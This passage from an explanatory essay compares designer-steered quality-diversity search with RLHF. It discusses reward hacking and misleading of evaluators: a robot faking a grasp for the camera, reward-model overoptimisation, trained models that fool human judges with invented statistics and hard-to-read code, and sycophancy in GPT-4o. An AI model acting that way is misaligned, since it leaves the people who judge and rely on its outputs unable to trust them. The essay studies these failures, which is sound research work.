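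The penalty also had to be very strong. The best value of w was 10 for the paths and 200 for the robot, or 120 according to Hagg's thesis. If the old scores are positive, a w of 10 makes the new score negative for any design with a drift above 0.1, so that design ranks below every design that stays close to the selection, however high its old score. Hagg and colleagues describe the penalty as lying between 0 and 1, though, so the software may have scaled it differently.

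A penalised design can still keep its cell if no better design is found for it. Hagg and colleagues prefer this to an empty cell because designers benefit from seeing alternatives at an early stage. They suggest displaying each design's drift so that the designer can tell which ones match the selection.

### What the penalty does to an exploit

UDQD may find a replacement for a rejected exploit because the exploit scores lower in the next search. V, from the earlier example, is an exploit with a computed score of 70, and W is a sound design with a score of 58 that belongs in the same cell. The designer rejects V, and w is 0.5.

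| Design | Old score | Drift | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 70 | 1 | 35.0 |
| W, if it differs from V | 58 | 0.25 | 50.8 |
| W, if it resembles V | 58 | 0.8 | 34.8 |

If W differs enough from V, it replaces V in the cell as soon as the search finds W again. If W resembles V, the penalty lowers both scores and V narrowly keeps the cell. A stronger penalty would put W ahead, but it would also further lower the scores of all other sound designs close to one the designer rejected.

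UDQD does not record why the designer left a design out. A sound shell that was slightly too long for the project counts as rejected, just like an exploit, and the search moves away from both. The designer does not have to work out what is wrong with the score, but UDQD can only infer the designer's objection from parameter distances.

When the designer selects V by mistake, its drift is 0 and it keeps all 70 points. Its variants lose very little, while sound designs elsewhere may lose a lot, so the penalty now helps the exploit. Hagg and colleagues note that if a user occasionally misclassifies a design, this will cause unexpected behaviour and may require several rounds of selection. They expect that a designer could withdraw a choice by removing its penalty from the score, but they did not test how this would affect the search. By then the archive would contain high-scoring descendants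 of V, which would remain after the penalty was removed.

### Comparing what designs look like

Part of UDQD's difficulty with the robot came from comparing parameters instead of results. Comparing shapes by their parameters can cause the same problem. Hagg's example is a triangle rotated by 120 degrees, which looks the same but has different parameters. When he arranged 4,096 shapes by their parameters, some identical shapes were far apart and some different ones were close together. Arranging them by their pixels separated the kinds of shape much better.

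His later system, HyperPref, therefore trains a neural network to compress a picture of each design into two numbers and measures drift by comparing those numbers. Its penalty is also gentler. Designs with a drift of up to 0.5 keep their whole score, and above that the score falls linearly to zero at a drift of 1. V would score 0. If W had a drift of 0.8, it would keep 40% of its 58 points, or 23.2, and win the cell even though it resembles V.

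This should work best for exploits with a visible flaw, such as a shell without room for a rider. If a surrogate overrates one of two shells that look alike, HyperPref cannot distinguish them using the pictures, so it penalises both or neither.

Hagg demonstrated HyperPref on simple outlines, again with simulated designers. In one case the designers wanted ninja stars and started from shapes scored on symmetry. In the other they wanted wing profiles and started from shapes scored on the distance between their centre of mass and the centre of the surrounding box. Two rounds of selection produced outlines close to what he expected. The wing profiles were not scored on drag or lift, so the demonstration shows that selection can guide shape, but not that it helps to find good wings.

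### Tests with real people

Rules or artificial users made the choices in the published tests of PRODUQD, UC-ME, UDQD and HyperPref. The UC-ME paper proposes a trial with experienced designers as the next step and warns that people might find complex floor plans harder to compare than the artificial users did.

The closest test with people comes from *Preference-Learning Emitters for Mixed-Initiative Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros, 2022), which describes a system that designs spaceships for the video game Space Engineers. The player sees a MAP-Elites archive and picks a spaceship to evolve. The software generates new ships from that choice, then runs further steps automatically, using a model of the player's earlier choices to pick the parents. The score stays fixed and measures how closely a ship's proportions match those of more than 200 player-built ships.

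The model can give a single choice a lot of influence. In one version the team tried, a cell with preference value L becomes a parent with a probability proportional to exp(L/τ), where τ starts at 0.5 in the setting that worked best. Suppose the player has picked from one cell, which now has a value of 1, and 20 other cells have a value of 0. The chosen cell would supply the parent in 27% of the automatic steps, compared with under 5% if the software picked at random. If the chosen ship was an exploit, the software would breed from it in all of those hidden steps.

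In the team's own tests, the model reduced the time needed to find playable and attractive ships. The team itself also judged how well the results matched the user's wishes. Always breeding from the user's last choice gave results that matched almost perfectly but held few surprises, while choosing parents at random gave results that mostly didn't match.

Players of the game then tried four versions without knowing which was which. They evolved ships for six rounds with each version, chose a favourite from each and then ranked the four. Gallotta and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the versions that learned preferences and the simpler ones. The study may have missed a small benefit, but it gives no evidence that real users gain from this kind of steering. It also didn't measure how often users detect faulty ships, because nobody planted any.

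Other studies let people influence the search without modelling their preferences, as in the car game from Walton and colleagues. Huang and colleagues started MAP-Elites from 30 robots, of which students had designed 0, 5, 15, 25 or 30. The team used only the students' top designs, presumably ranked by computed score, which would have filtered the human contribution before the search began.

### When human judgement becomes part of the score

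When the designer only makes the final choice, the archive is complete before they see it, so the search cannot have favoured designs that this designer tends to approve. With PRODUQD and UC-ME, the designer's choices decide which designs breed, and with UDQD they also change the score. The search then optimises for human approval along with drag or room area. UDQD's record of a selection works like a small reward model, which predicts the outputs people would prefer.

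The original score for the maze had no term for the right exit, and only a third of the paths used it. A user who chose only at the end could have picked one of those paths but not improved it. Steering raised the share to 72% and gave the search thousands of generations to shorten the paths the user wanted. An engineer who cannot write a formula for a comfortable velomobile might get better shells in the same way, provided that the comfortable ones lie near each other in the space the software uses to compare them.

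Steering also favors exploits whose flaws the designer cannot see. Suppose an archive contains 100 exploits, half with a visible flaw and half with a hidden one. In each round, the designer rejects 90% of those with a visible flaw but only 10% of those with a hidden flaw. Suppose also that survivors pass on their flaws and that no new kinds of exploit appear.

| Round | Visible exploits | Hidden exploits | Detection rate, % |
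|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 5 | 45 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 11 |

The designer is as careful in the third round as in the first, but the detection rate has dropped from 50% to 11% because nearly all the remaining exploits are hidden. If the survivors breed and refill the archive, it may contain as many exploits as before. The designer would see fewer obvious mistakes each time and might conclude that the archive was improving. These numbers are invented, and no experiment with an archive has measured such a decline.

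A colleague who didn't help steer the search would probably miss the same hidden flaws when looking at the same pictures, so the last few candidates still need checking with a more accurate solver or a physical test.

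## How the final choice compares with preference feedback in language-model training

Developers of language models train them on preference feedback, people's judgements of which output is better, and collect far more of it than any of these design tools do. Like an architect's judgement of a layout, this feedback brings in goals that nobody has a formula for. But the training then searches for outputs that people will approve of, so it can favour outputs with flaws that people overlook, whereas a search for low drag does not favour a flaw for being hard to see.

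### From comparisons to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games without giving them a score to maximise. A person watched two clips of one or two seconds each and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. From these choices the team fitted a reward model, a neural network that gives every output a number r. The fitting adjusts these numbers until they match the choices as well as possible under the formula

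P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, this gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), so the model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. If people actually pick A nine times out of ten, fitting the model widens the gap between r(A) and r(B) from 1 to about 2.2. Chess rating systems similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

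Preference feedback suits goals that are easy to recognise and hard to define. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers spent two hours writing a formula for the same task and got a less elegant backflip.

With a language model, people compare written answers instead of clips. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons and then adjust the language model so that answers with a high r become more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers also keep the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model has learned only from outputs like the ones people compared. The training maximises

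average r − λ × KL(π, π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained one, and λ (lambda) sets how much closeness counts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's outputs y. Suppose the starting model gives each of two answers half the time, and the trained model gives one of them 70% of the time. The divergence is then 0.7 × log 1.4 + 0.3 × log 0.6, or about 0.08.

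*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method does this by rewriting the preference formula in terms of the language model's own probabilities. If people prefer a flawed answer, the model is still trained on that preference.

Human approval may be only one of several signals in language-model training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company updates the models in ChatGPT by first training a model on good answers written by people or by existing models, then applying reinforcement learning with rewards from a variety of sources. The rewards reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules, and whether users like them. OpenAI does not say how it weights these rewards,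 so outsiders cannot tell how much the result depends on approval.

### A hand in front of the camera

In one of the 2017 experiments, people judged videos of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reports that the robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

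Krcah's toppling poles scored well on a formula meant to measure jumping, and he saw the problem as soon as he watched them, whereas the hand fooled the people watching it. OpenAI describes only this one case and does not count how often similar ones occurred.

Christiano and colleagues also found that when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies that any viewer could have spotted as a failure. Collecting new comparisons during training helps because people see the strange behaviour and can rate it lower.

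The Pong rallies and the robot hand correspond to two kinds of error in SAIL, because a reward model approximates people's judgments much as a surrogate approximates a simulator. The Pong rallies illustrate an error in the reward model. Asking people again exposes it, just as simulating a shell again exposes an error in the surrogate. The robot hand illustrates an error in people's own judgment, which corresponds to an error in the simulator. Asking people again from the same camera angle will probably produce the same mistake, so somebody has to check in another way, for example with a second camera.

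### How far optimisation against a reward model can go

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the first kind of error. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of the labels. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's score and treated the large model's score as the truth.

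One way they did this was best-of-n selection. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. The divergence from ordinary answers is log n − (n − 1)/n. As n grew, the true score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in the true score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

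| Answers to pick from (n) | Divergence | d | True gain, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 |

Picking from 22,000 answers gives a worse result than picking from 148, although the winner's score from the small reward model keeps rising. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000.

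Reinforcement learning produced the same rise and fall, but it followed a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this formula also fits methods without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges which answers are better.

Lucky errors alone would not explain the fall in true scores. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus random noise with the same spread as the true scores. An answer that scores 10 points above average is then, on average, only 5 points better than average. The best-scoring answers are overrated, as the elites in a prediction map tend to be, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Gao and colleagues prove this for simple kinds of noise. Since the true scores in their experiments fell, either the errors followed another pattern or something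 besides luck caused the fall.

More comparisons led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the benefit grows. In their simplified model, the true gain can be at most

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

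where M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest divergence allowed, σ is the spread of true quality among outputs, and p is the share of all outputs that could answer a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is large, raising M from 600 to 300,000 lifts the limit from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Five hundred times as much data therefore buys 37% more improvement.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), which fitted far better than growth proportional to M or √M, although log M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model. A reward model trained on few comparisons therefore supports only mild optimisation. The same limit may apply to design tools that run thousands of generations after a handful of choices. However, the formula assumes that each output's quality is independent of the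 others, and neighbouring designs in an archive are often similar.

These experiments measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. They used no human judges, and a human reviewer might well have noticed the bad answers.

### Whether trained models mislead the people who judge them

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the second kind of error with human evaluators. One language model answered questions about long stories by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Another wrote short programs. The evaluators judged outputs from each model before and after preference training, without knowing which version had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with the story in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students who knew the programming language judged the programs.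 They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

The training increased approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The table shows how often evaluators withheld approval on tasks that both versions of the model got wrong. These figures are calculated from the published false-positive rates.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs caught before training, % | Caught after training, % |
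|---|---|---|
| Questions, human ratings of similar arguments | 59.0 | 34.9 |
| Questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 53.3 | 29.8 |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 70.4 | 52.1 |

Nobody has measured detection rates like these for archives, although a wrong answer is not necessarily an exploit. With the first reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all outputs after training, which is worse than tossing a coin. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort does not explain the drop in accuracy.

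The trained model's arguments contained invented statistics and cherry-picked evidence from the story, but they were self-contradictory less often than before training. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

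In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious faults in the set-up. The reward model did not receive the story, so it could not assess whether an answer was right. The language model received only the first part of each story during training. In an estimated 86 to 88% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to answer, so the model could raise its reward only by giving answers that sounded right.

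They repeated one of the three experiments with the full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy was close to chance, but the exploitation did not return. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They inspected the programming experiment without rerunning it, and about a third of its problem descriptions had also lost their endings.

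The critique does not invalidate the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these trained models, but ordinary training would probably produce a smaller effect. When a model can answer correctly, doing so is often the easiest way to win approval. The danger should be greatest for requests that the model cannot handle and people cannot check.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid annotators from ordinary users, and consider it established that training on users' reactions has led a commercial model to mislead people. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

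The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and did not publish a test that isolates the effect of the buttons.

Before release, the model did well in most automatic evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The company began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

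The trial users could not provide an independent check, because the training had rewarded what users like. The experts applied other standards, and some of them noticed a problem. Similarly, in the rock-layer case, the team was delighted with the scores until an expert looked at the layouts. The OpenAI example is only one case, though, and the company does not say how many experts had doubts or how often their doubts about other models proved wrong.

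Researchers have since tried to explain the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier tests showed where sycophancy occurs but did not identify its cause. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) summarises a proposed mechanism, in which the reward model learns to reward agreement itself if answers that endorse the user's view already tend to win comparisons. Training then strengthens the tendency to agree. *Via Negativa* also claims that no amount of preference data can solve this. That goes further than OpenAI's account, in which a different mix of rewards held sycophancy down. However, OpenAI does not say whether its main reward also came from human preferences.

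### Why training can amplify a human mistake

Suppose a starting model answers a question correctly half the time and wrongly otherwise, and 70% of people prefer the wrong answer because it sounds more confident. The fitted reward is then higher for the wrong answer by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. According to Aouad and colleagues, the model that optimally balances reward and closeness to the starting model gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ).

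| Weight on staying close (λ) | Wrong answers after training, % | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 99 | 0.62 |

When 70% of people make the same mistake, a language model strongly optimised on their preferences makes it 99% of the time. A designer prone to the same mistake picks the worse of two shells 70% of the time, and no later step increases the error. The worse shell was already in the archive because of its computed score, so the designer's mistake played no part in creating it.

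That score does not depend on what people notice. The archive keeps a tiny shell with no room for a rider, or an ordinary-looking shell whose drag is underestimated, if its predicted drag is the lowest in its cell. An archive is therefore likely to contain some exploits that a reviewer can see, as the first velomobile map did.

A result from Wen and colleagues supports this contrast. When they trained language models on correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgement, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often. But a flow simulator has errors that optimisation can exploit, unlike a record of correct answers. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of optimisation directly, using the same designs and reviewers.

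### When archive exploits are just as hard to catch

An exploit can be invisible to a reviewer even when nothing has selected for invisibility. A reviewer cannot see drag in a picture, and so would probably miss most simulator errors that favour a shell.

In the programming experiment, the reward did not come from people. A program earned it by passing the two simplest tests for its problem. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. The training then produced programs that passed such tests, and evaluators who wrote similar ones accepted them. This suggests that a computed score can also select flaws that reviewers miss, if the score and the reviewers' checks have the same gaps. A designer who checks a shell in the same solver that produced its score faces this risk.

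The designer may also choose by score, as many of the students in the car game did. In their case, the search had optimised the same number on which they based their approval.

Even without steering, the exploits that remain after repeated searches can also be mostly hidden ones, because engineers who correct the score between searches can fix only the flaws they notice. This process is slower than preference training and uses far fewer human judgements. This is an inference, since published accounts rarely cover all of a score's revisions.

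Steering the search makes the process more like preference feedback, and UDQD makes the user's approval part of the score by modeling their choices. In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a hybrid that asks people which designs are similar and uses their answers to set the archive's features, while the score is still computed rather than rated by people.

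### Picking the best of n outputs

Best-of-n selection lies between a final choice and preference training. The language model writes several answers, one is picked, and the model does not change. If a reward model picks the answer, the result still depends on predicted approval. But picking a bad answer does not make similar answers more likely later, as it would in reinforcement learning, which trains the model toward that answer, or in MAP-Elites, which generates new solutions from it.

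Generating more candidate answers makes it more likely that the highest-scoring one exploits the reward model. Suppose 5% of answers are exploits and always outscore the sound ones. The highest-scoring of four answers is then an exploit 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). This rises to 56% with 16 answers and 96% with 64.

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n needs much less divergence than reinforcement learning to reach the same point. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods had fairly similar true scores, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Leaving the language model unchanged, as best-of-n does, therefore did not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

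A person can also pick the best of n samples, as Midjourney's users do when they choose one of its four pictures. Choosing from an archive works the same way with a larger n. If the 625 designs in a full 25 by 25 map were random samples, picking one would correspond to a divergence of about 5.4, more than picking the best of 148. The designer takes whichever design impresses them most, so a convincing exploit has an advantage at this step that it didn't have during the search. Choosing from an archive applies this selection by approval once, while preference training applies it repeatedly.

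Best-of-n draws its answers before anything has scored them, so if 5% of answers are exploits, a person looking at 20 will see one on average. Every design in an archive is there because it had the highest computed score in its cell, and this selection favours exploits. But the archive guarantees variety, whereas 20 answers from one language model may share the same mistake, which comparing them would not reveal.

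### How much information people provide

Choosing one of 625 equally likely designs conveys at most log₂ 625, or about 9.3 bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a person has to pick one of two outputs, the comparison conveys at most one bit. Aouad and colleagues took the prompts for their experiments from *Arena human preference 140k*, a public collection that LMArena released in 2025. Judging by its name, it holds about 140,000 comparisons.

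| Human judgement | Number of choices | Information, bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| One design from a full 25 by 25 map | 1 | 9.3 |
| Ten rounds of UC-ME, one plan in four | 10 | 20 |
| Comparisons for the robot's backflip | 900 | 900 |
| Comparisons for one Atari game | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| LMArena's collection | about 140,000 | about 140,000 |

The LMArena collection could contain as much information as 15,000 final choices, but the true figure must be lower because people disagree and make mistakes. If people had picked the wrong output in a random third of the comparisons, each comparison would convey only about 0.08 bits. The collection would then hold around 11,000 bits, which is still more than a thousand final choices would provide.

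Bits measure how much a computer can learn from a choice, not how well the person made it. A designer who spends 30 seconds on each of 625 shells works for more than five hours to produce 9.3 bits. Christiano's evaluators produced that many in under a minute. The designer, working more slowly, can use knowledge of the rider, the factory and the budget, but the choice records little of it.

### New cases, tests and the cost of a mistake

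A reward model can score outputs that nobody has compared. Aouad and colleagues tested theirs on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. When a designer chooses a shell, the next vehicle still needs a new choice, and the record of the last one doesn't include the designer's reasons. This wastes effort, but it also limits the effect of a mistake. A designer who overlooks a weak joint ends up with one faulty shell, while a reward model that scores confident answers too highly does so for every new prompt.

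Architects' judgements can serve both purposes. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues collected 90,000 comparisons, which apply to floor plans nobody had yet drawn. The comparisons probably hold less information than their number suggests, because a ranking of four plans yields six comparisons but has only 24 possible outcomes, or 4.6 bits.

Before anyone uses a chosen shell, an engineer can test that exact shape by running it in a better solver and by building and riding a prototype. A developer can test a language model only on a sample of prompts, and users will send others. OpenAI lists evaluation sets, hands-on sessions with experts, safety tests and trials with users as checks, and GPT-4o's update went through this process. With some outputs, such as programs, people can still test each answer before using it, but they can't do this with personal advice. A longer set of tests than an evaluator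 would write in ten minutes would have exposed many of the faulty programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

A mistake in a language model reaches many people at once. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. OpenAI could return everyone to the previous version in about 24 hours, but that did not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice. A badly chosen housing layout affects a few hundred residents, who may have to live with it for decades. The layout is easy to replace while it exists only on a screen, so an architect gains most by checking it before construction starts.
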